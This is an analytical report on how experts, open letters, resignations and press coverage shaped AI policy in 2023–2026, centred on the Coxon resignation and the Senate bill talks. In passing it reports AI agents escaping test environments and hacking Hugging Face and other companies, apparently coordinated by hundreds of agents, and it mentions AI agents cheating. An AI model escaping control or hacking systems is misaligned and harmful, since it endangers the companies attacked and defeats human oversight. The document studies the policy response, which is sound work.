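### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signers at the launch, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 within a week. The signers included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and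 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who urged investors to think twice.

The statement's supporters had specific complaints. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February and the company's alleged attempts to weaken bills in California and New York. But the statement ends with a call for people to reject what it calls the company's attempt to amass power, not with a request that Anthropic could meet, such as restoring the promise to pause.

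The share sale went ahead and raised about $81 billion. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week but stood about 45 percent above it on 4 December. Share prices move for many reasons, so neither figure measures the statement's effect. Anthropic had told investors in its filing that the practice the signers warned about, using each version of Claude to help build the next, was a competitive advantage. By early December it had announced no change of policy in response, though only two and a half weeks had passed.

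### Which demands succeed

| Demand | What changed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Drop OpenAI's exit clauses | OpenAI removed them and released most former staff | 6 days |
| Stop Brockman funding the super PAC | He gave no second $25 million | About 4 months |
| Protect employees who warn about risks | California protected some of them | Almost 16 months |
| Give safety work priority at OpenAI (Leike) | OpenAI had disbanded his team and did not restore it | No success |
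| Earn better grades in the *AI Safety Index* | Anthropic rose from C to C+, for unclear reasons | 7 months |
| Reduce cheating by AI agents | Nothing yet | Under a week |
| Reject Anthropic's claim to be safe | No change announced | Under 3 weeks |

These cases fit the idea that developers are quicker to fix embarrassing problems that are narrow and need few resources than to change their development plans. The best comparison comes from a single week at OpenAI, when the executives and the press attention were the same. That week the company withdrew the disputed voice and dropped the exit clauses, but it did not bring back its team on long-term risks, to which it had promised 20 percent of its computing power. Keeping that promise would have taken resources from its products. By August 2024 nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left, according to Kokotajlo in Goldman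 (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*.

The exit clauses threatened the savings of nearly every employee, so even people with no interest in AI risk had reason to complain. That may have mattered more than how little the company lost by dropping the clauses. Few safety demands offer staff a similar personal benefit, so the six-day reversal is probably a poor guide to how quickly others will succeed.

Both clear successes of public pressure happened at OpenAI, whose staff had already helped overturn a board decision, so the same tactics may work less well at a company with less restless employees. Failed private complaints and ignored letters rarely become famous, so the well-known cases make publicity look more effective than it is.

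Developers sometimes change their development plans after a clear failure, as OpenAI did with its September halt, but no campaign had asked for it. Without such an incident, an expert would probably do better to ask a company for one checkable step, such as publishing how many days outside testers had with each model. A company can grant that more easily than a general slowdown, and refusing it would be embarrassing.

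### What it costs the expert

Kokotajlo kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI but remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined. Former employees can therefore be free to give an opinion but still face legal risk if they publish the evidence for it. The 2024 release made some later criticism safer. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked a court to accept a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

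Staff who speak out can also lose their jobs, although the reasons are often disputed. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all recently voiced alarm in public. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

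OpenAI said the fired employees had mishandled sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni calls the company's stated reason a pretext and denies sharing its intellectual property. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The public evidence does not settle who is right.

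The dismissals could discourage others from speaking, whichever account is true. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the three researchers' worry that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside assessors, and OpenAI agreed. It announced the embedded assessments in November, but Altman had promised outside access before the dismissals, so their letter can't be credited for them.

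A safety researcher who resigns with a public warning, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in September 2026, also loses access to unreleased models and to meetings about their release. Colleagues who stay may resent the publicity or find that managers trust them less. Achiam objected to the 2024 letter partly because of this loss of trust.

Objecting privately can also put an employee's job at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, says that the company fired him in 2024 after he sent its board a memo about poor security, and that it told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. Employees who expect to be fired either way have less reason to keep their complaints private.

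## Press coverage, open letters and the political agenda

OpenAI's staff forced a change within a week of reading about their exit agreements in the press. Legislators and ministers usually respond more slowly to stories about AI because they have many other public problems to deal with.

### From an editor to the agenda

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular chatbot will help users break into other people's home routers. If an editor decides the finding is news and runs the story, people discuss it and a few write to their representatives, whose aides count the messages and may have read the story themselves. A committee chair who notices the interest may then hold a hearing, which puts the problem on the agenda, but someone still has to draft a rule and find the votes for it.

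Experts can skip some of these steps. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he posted a thread on social media rather than going through editors. A minister can also act on a newspaper article before any voter complains.

Messages from constituents have the best evidence of an effect on votes. Daniel Bergan, a scholar of political communication, worked on two randomised studies of state legislators. In New Hampshire, emails about a smoke-free workplace bill raised support for it by about 20 percentage points. In Michigan, phone calls about a school bullying bill raised support by about 12 points. Both campaigns concerned a particular bill, but news stories about AI often don't give worried readers anything specific to ask for.

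### Whom journalists quote

Independent researchers are at a disadvantage in getting press coverage. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned 300 AI academics up to September 2019, the 150 most cited in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The roughly 16 percent with ties to industry received 64.8 percent of the news mentions but only 18.3 percent of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had no mentions.

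Interviews with British technology journalists suggest that large companies' press offices send reporters a steady supply of stories. They also suggest that reporters short of time go back to people who speak well, and that some reuse quotations from other outlets, so one appearance leads to several more.

Companies also hire academics who are already famous, so the figures don't prove that an industry job gets an academic into the news. They also predate ChatGPT by three years, and reporters' habits may have changed since. Still, an independent expert can copy the easiest part of the companies' method by answering reporters quickly and in plain language.

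Coverage can also distort what experts ask for. In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), published the same day, distinguished the request for tools from a call to slow down. A legislator who saw only the CNN report could have misunderstood the request.

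### What a news story does to public discussion

Researchers can rarely randomise the news, because editors decide what to publish. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, spent nearly five years persuading news outlets to let them do it. Their 35 main experiments used 33 outlets, most of them small. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks they expected to be similar and randomly chose which week the articles would run. They then compared how much Americans discussed the policy area on Twitter in the two weeks.

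Discussion rose by 19.4 percent on the first day. Over the week, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7 percent of an average day's volume. The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans and disappeared by about the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles.

The study by King and colleagues is strong evidence that even a few small outlets can start a national discussion. None of the 11 policy areas they studied was AI, and they mostly chose quiet weeks, so the effect during an election or a war could be different. They also measured only public posts, while studies that compare private lobbying with public campaigns follow issues through to a decision. Because the effect faded so quickly, an expert who can choose when to publish should probably do so just before a hearing or a vote.

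People can discuss a subject more without changing their minds about it. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments conducted with Focus Online, a large German news site, with about 15,000 participants in total. Participants saw accurate or false news about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equality. The news had a large effect on their factual beliefs but almost none on their policy preferences, at least in the short term.

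If AI is similar, an article about a dangerous model will inform readers without increasing their support for regulation. That matters less where most people already favour regulation, as ControlAI's poll suggested they do in Britain, because coverage then only has to make the issue matter more to them.

### Public attention and Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether public attention to AI predicts attention in Congress. The data cover January 2017 to December 2019 and contain 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keywords to find messages about innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries, mainly China.

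The first model is a regression of one weekly count on another:

C(t) = a + b × P(t) + e(t)

C(t) is the number of AI tweets from Congress in week t, P(t) is the number from the public, and e(t) is the part of C(t) that P(t) does not explain. Attention in one week resembles attention in the week before, so an ordinary regression could show a link between two series merely because both are rising. Schiff therefore described e(t) with an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors. This first model can detect a response within the same week. The second model, a vector autoregression, can detect a delayed response because it relates the attention of the public, Congress and the newspaper to that of all three in the previous two weeks.

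The table gives results from the first model. The third column shows how many more tweets Congress posted when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually varied.

| Subject | Usual tweets from Congress per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
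| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Public attention predicted attention in Congress only for AI in general and for innovation. Congress's tweets predicted rises of less than 3 percent in public attention. The second model gave similar results, and public attention accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. More *New York Times* coverage was also associated with more tweets from Congress, but less consistently. Schiff concludes that the public has a "heightened but ultimately limited role" in setting the agenda.

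The evidence for the conditions is weaker than the evidence for the overall link. The estimate for ethics is more than half as large as the one for innovation, so there may be a link that the data are too sparse to confirm. Schiff also warns that the results don't prove causation, because one event, such as a product launch, could prompt both the public and Congress to tweet. People who use the hashtag #AI are an unusual sample of voters, and members of Congress can tweet about AI without committing to a bill.

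The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost zero to about half over the three years, while the share of the public's tweets that did so grew only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. The hashtag's users therefore probably did not drive the change. Experts, campaign groups and journalists could plausibly have done so, but the study did not test them separately.

### Four open letters

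An open letter gives editors a story they would not otherwise have, because its signatories are newsworthy. Four letters about advanced AI have drawn wide attention.

| Letter | Signers | Request | Traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | 31,810 on the organiser's page | All AI labs should pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No pause; 12 members of the European Parliament promised rules for foundation models |
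| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | More than 350 at launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | The president of the European Commission quoted it in a speech; campaigners use it in briefings |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | More than 50,000 | Ban the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None clear |
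| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; state lawmakers used similar wording |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) did not bring about the six-month pause it called for, as MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted. The institute claimed wider effects in its press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), listing a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These all came after the letter, but ChatGPT had launched four months before it and was attracting politicians' attention anyway.

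The strongest link between the pause letter and the political agenda is in the EU. In an April 2023 letter, 12 Members of the European Parliament promised to write rules for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, into the AI Act (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). They also asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a summit. According to The Jerusalem Post, all 12 were working on the EU's AI legislation. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes them as agreeing with the pause letter's "core message" but not with its "more alarmist statements".

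The final EU AI Act contained rules for general-purpose AI, and Britain hosted an AI summit in November 2023. But EU governments had agreed in December 2022, before the pause letter was published, that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. The letter probably made the subject more urgent for people already drafting the Act, and there is no sign that it supplied any of their text.

Many signers seem to have wanted the attention of developers, regulators and the public. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies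 "some cover" for being cautious. The sample is small, and the people who replied may not be typical.

The Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI is a single sentence, which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted in full in her annual address in September 2023. In the same speech she proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The statement may not have prompted the British AI summit, although Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement's publication. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement came out, and they had already mentioned existential threats in a joint declaration. All three then signed the statement, so politicians heard the same message in public and in private from some of the same people.

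The signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. No government seems to have moved towards the requested ban as a result. The request was far more than any one official could grant, and few of the signers had influence with decision-makers. The letter may have helped campaigners in ways that are hard to trace.

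The 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A launch-day copy of the list has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) reproduces a rough estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

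Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with the wording of this letter, so it should not be treated as pressure from dissidents. Altman had also discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. If the government builds the tools, it will be hard to tell whether the letter or those conversations persuaded it.

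In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to cooperate to "pace the frontier", in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They probably took the phrase from the employees' letter, although Anthropic had published similar arguments in June. State lawmakers can support the request but cannot set up an international effort.

The number of signatures on the four letters was a poor predictor of their effect. A single quotable sentence signed by a few hundred people had a clearer effect than a call for a ban signed by 50,000.

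### A newspaper essay and a scenario

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who had studied machine learning at university, published an essay in the *Financial Times* on 13 April 2023. He argued that a few companies were racing towards "God-like AI" with too little oversight and that governments should slow them down. On 18 June the British government named him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend.

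The timing suggests that the essay helped Hogarth get the job leading the taskforce, but he was already known in the field as co-author of an annual report on the state of AI. The government had announced the taskforce in March, before the essay appeared, so he did not cause its creation. Leading it gave him more room to influence what it did. Under him, it concentrated on testing advanced models for dangers, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

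*AI 2027* reached a more senior reader but had less visible effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had refused to sign its exit agreement, published the scenario with four co-writers in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research. In one ending, the United States keeps racing China and the AI kills humanity. In the other, the leading company slows down and keeps control. The forecasts behind the story are in separate supplements, so a busy official can read it without them.

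The following month Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. That July the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, which was mainly about building AI faster. Reading the scenario may have helped Vance understand the danger better, which would be conceptual use, but the policy did not move towards the slowdown. Readers also cannot raise objections with a written scenario and get a reply, so its writers would probably have gained more from a follow-up meeting than from another thousand readers.

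### Do letters blur disagreement or advertise the technology?

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted different things, according to comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, preferred that the companies design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

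Nate Soares of MIRI made a sharper complaint, which thezvi quotes. He thought the phrase "emerging risks" would make the public think of hacking, while signers could privately mean the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it, arguing that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signers.

An open letter whose signers disagree on details can still help set the agenda, because officials at that stage mainly need to know that many insiders want the tools. It is much less useful at the drafting stage, when officials will ask which tools to build and the signers will give different answers. Publishing the signers' comments beside the letter helps, because an aide can see the disagreements before inviting anyone to testify.

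Other critics say that warnings about all-powerful AI advertise AI companies' products. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that the pause letter exaggerated what language models could do and distracted from the harm they were already causing. Suspicion that such warnings were advertising grew two months after the letter, when the heads of three AI companies signed the extinction statement.

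But many signers had nothing to sell, including academics such as Yoshua Bengio, and companies do not usually advertise by asking governments for the means to slow them down. By July 2026 there was also evidence of the danger beyond the signers' word, because OpenAI's models had just broken into another company. However, *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the companies gave up nothing by endorsing it. A better test of their sincerity will be whether they support a bill that lets a government force them to slow down.

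## The September 2026 resignation of an Anthropic researcher and what followed

Six weeks after employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a researcher at one of those companies, Anthropic, resigned publicly. Reuters judged that the reaction among lawmakers was broader than it had been to earlier safety warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Three weeks later, the Senate bill that had seemed most likely to pass had stalled.

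### The thread and the first week

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only in July 2026. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*.

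The researcher's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports the same number of views rather than people, which would count one reader several times.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By Thursday two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, had announced their resignations.

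Support from people who still worked at Anthropic made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks instead shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

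Lawmakers responded on Wednesday 9 September. Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and several Democratic senators called for new rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, who in August had urged the companies to pause, invited colleagues to a private briefing the following week. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. The resignation probably helped other experts reach lawmakers through an official channel.

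That day, OpenAI also emailed congressional offices to ask for safety legislation, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now".

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to increase their models' abilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Amodei had already signed the July letter, so Coxon did not give him the idea. But the essay came four days after Coxon's thread, while some of Amodei's own staff were publicly agreeing with Coxon, which probably made him speak sooner or more bluntly.

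On 13 September, Coxon told NBC that he would let AI companies regulate themselves while Congress worked out a long-term framework, according to Mint's *'They want to slow down'*. He thought laws requiring a "kill switch", a means of shutting a system down, would soon be out of date because a swarm of AI agents might already have spread across the internet.

### How the Senate bill stalled

Cruz was negotiating a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. They had not published a text. Aides and lobbyists described a draft, still under negotiation, that would:

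- give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm
- let the commerce secretary ask for proof of those steps and send government auditors to test models
- let the government block the release of an unsafe model, with a right for the company to challenge the decision in federal court
- stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

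These details come from Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, except those about the commerce secretary's powers, which come from Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described senators at odds over how far to go. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, had posted her concerns on 9 September, so the disagreement was already public when the talks seemed to be gaining momentum. The clause on state laws was another likely source of trouble, because House Republican leaders and the Trump administration wanted federal rules to override state ones, while many Democrats and some Republicans did not.

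President Trump made a deal harder on 14 September when he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Thune said the same day that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him. House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned on 13 September that rushing to regulate would mean losing the AI race to China.

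When the House returned on 14 September, it also had only four legislative days left before members went home to campaign for the midterm elections on 3 November. Democrats expected to win at least one chamber and seemed ready to wait, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the elections "essentially shut".

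A week later Thune still thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, according to *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026). But on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January.

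### The accord, the elections and the caucus

On the day of that report, Trump signed a voluntary AI accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Its main measures are internal and external audits, and it leaves room for later regulation, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

The accord is closer to what Coxon had recommended on television than the Senate bill was, but that is weak evidence of his influence. Trump already favoured self-policing by the industry. The White House had been discussing voluntary standards with developers since at least 1 July, and in August it reportedly finished a framework under which they would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. That framework dealt with hacking ability, so the auditors may have been added later.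 OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently backed independent watchdogs, and they are more likely than Coxon to have proposed the auditors.

In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have been concerned about local data centres and never have heard of Coxon.

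On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to bring in outside experts to brief members and respond quickly to AI incidents. According to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026), the founders said the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had shown why Congress needed to understand the risks.

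By early December lawmakers were circulating several bills and drafts but had not agreed on the main ideas. They also disagreed on whether to override state laws and whether to create a special committee on AI. Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, but he opposed taking the subject away from his committee (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

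The new majorities are too small to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. That is 11 more than the Democrats have in the Senate and as many as 31 more in the House.

### Who or what moved Congress

*The News International* makes the strongest claim for the resignation's influence, crediting it with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto the same bill. LaCasse, relaying Semafor's anonymous sources, reports that the resignation "motivated largely" the bill. But Thune was already working on the bill by late July, when he told Reuters it had occupied him "for quite a while".

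| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's thread started the Senate bill | No talks before 8 September, and a draft about self-improving AI | Thune was working on it by July; Cruz described its subject as biological and nuclear threats |
| The thread sped up existing talks | Earlier talks, then a burst of activity in which senators mention Coxon | Cruz discussed the thread and the bill on television the next day; senators hoped to introduce the bill within a week |
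| Escaped AI agents alarmed Congress | Bills and letters from late July that cite the hacks | Several of each, and the caucus founders still cited the hacks in November |
| Company heads moved Congress | Momentum after Amodei's essay on 12 September | Reports of momentum came two days before the essay, and the talks then stalled |

The record shows that the thread did not start the bill. The anonymous sources may have meant only that the thread made the talks more urgent, which fits the dates. They also had a reason to tie the bill to the biggest story of the week, because a bill is easier to pass when it responds to public alarm.

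There is good evidence that the escaped agents influenced lawmakers before Coxon resigned. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require a kill switch. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker dated the day Coxon resigned, describes the bill as a response to hacks by rogue models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

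The pressure continued through August, when twenty House Democrats asked for hearings with AI chief executives and a review by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 OpenAI agents had coordinated the attack (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Some of July's activity was too early to be a response even to the hacks. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on the same day as OpenAI's admission, so his staff must have written it beforehand. Two days is also a short time to draft the kill-switch bill from scratch. These bills look like what Kingdon described, solutions developed before the problem they are later attached to.

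The escapes alone don't easily explain why the reaction widened so much in the second week of September. Lawmakers who rarely speak about AI joined in, and Cruz said the thread was what had worried him. But Congress was about to return from its summer recess, and some members would have raised the hacks then anyway. Senator Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI, sent the day after the thread, was about the Hugging Face hack, as were similar requests from other lawmakers in previous weeks.

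The timing of company lobbying's influence is the hardest to establish, because much of the lobbying is private. Altman met Cruz on 29 July, and OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, before the reports of momentum. Many AI companies would welcome the clause limiting state laws. It could have come from them, or from Republican negotiators who wanted it for their own reasons.

The thread and the escapes probably caused the September reaction together. Jan Leike's public resignation from OpenAI in 2024 prompted no comparable rush in Congress, perhaps because no AI agent had yet broken into another company. If the reaction needed both the hacks and an insider's warning, each counts fully as an influence, and assigning Coxon a percentage of the credit would be meaningless.

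Counting lawmakers' statements could reduce the uncertainty. If the trend that Segerie reported had continued, a little over 50 members of Congress would have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by the time Coxon resigned. A jump above that trend in late July would suggest that the escapes drew lawmakers' attention, and a jump in the week of 8 September would suggest that the thread did, although the approaching end of the recess would still make the cause harder to identify.

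### Influence at each stage

Coxon had the clearest effect on the agenda. Cruz's remarks and Luna's request for a special session came within a day, and neither would have been likely in that form without him. It is less clear how long the effect lasted. By December, Nat Purser, from an institute that supports compulsory AI audits, was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, citing public engagement and new state laws. Coxon may have contributed to that engagement, but so did the hacks, the election campaign and the company heads' warnings.

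There is no sign that Coxon influenced the drafting of the Senate bill. He proposed no text, and the reported clauses do not follow his advice. Lieu's use of the thread was symbolic, in Weiss's terms. He called it "exhibit number 739" for the kill-switch bill, which he had introduced in July and which was the type of law Coxon doubted.

Coxon's warning may have influenced a bill in the House. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking a broad AI bill from July. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Coxon's warning centred on this, but OpenAI raised the same concern on 9 September, so the changes to the bill can't show whose warning Trahan's staff had in mind. Dated drafts of the Senate bill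 from before and after 8 September would be the best evidence on its wording, but the senators have not released any.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December. The obstacles were Trump's opposition, the short calendar and disagreement over the bill's reach, which a resignation could not remove. In California, Newsom had signed two laws by the week of the resignation or shortly afterwards, one to designate independent organisations that assess frontier models and one to register AI auditors. The legislature must have done most of the work on them before Coxon wrote anything, which fits the view that a proposal needs to be ready before attention arrives.

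No federal statute is in force, so officials can implement only the voluntary accord, whose first deadlines have not yet passed. The chief executives who called for a slower pace in September have faced few tests of whether they will slow down. The Associated Press reported in December that companies were still pressing ahead with more advanced models, and the public record does not show whether any of them is moving more slowly than it would have without the thread.

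## Studies that compare private access with public campaigns

In the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, members of Congress read his thread, received invitations to a private expert briefing and got emails from OpenAI. Because these happened together, we can't tell from this episode which mattered most. Researchers have compared such routes more directly, though not for AI. Some asked academics what had worked for them, some asked officials where they find expertise, and some followed many lobbying campaigns through to a decision.

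### What researchers report

Nelson, Bozeman and colleagues (2023), in *How do academic public administration and public policy researchers affect policymaking?*, surveyed people who had published in seven leading journals on government and policy between 2015 and 2019. Of the 1,352 authors they could reach, 409 replied, or about 30 percent. Their response rate of 47.5 percent is the share of articles for which at least one author replied.

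Respondents rated how much each of 16 activities had affected policy or administration over their careers, using a scale of 0 ("not important"), 1 ("somewhat important"), 2 ("very important") and 3 ("the single most important"). The table gives the average rating for ten of the activities. Practitioners are people who make or administer policy.

| Activity | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Practitioners used the research after direct contact with the researchers | 1.52 |
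| Answering practitioners' requests for ideas or advice | 1.45 |
| Expert advice | 1.44 |
| Practitioners used the research without any contact | 1.35 |
| Paid consulting | 1.02 |
| Newspaper and magazine coverage, apart from opinion pieces | 0.89 |
| Social media | 0.83 |
| Television and radio | 0.74 |
| Opinion pieces | 0.74 |
| Temporary job in a government agency | 0.49 |

Personal contact is rated more important than publicity, but not by much. Expert advice scores about half a point higher than newspaper coverage, on a scale where one point separates "somewhat" from "very" important.

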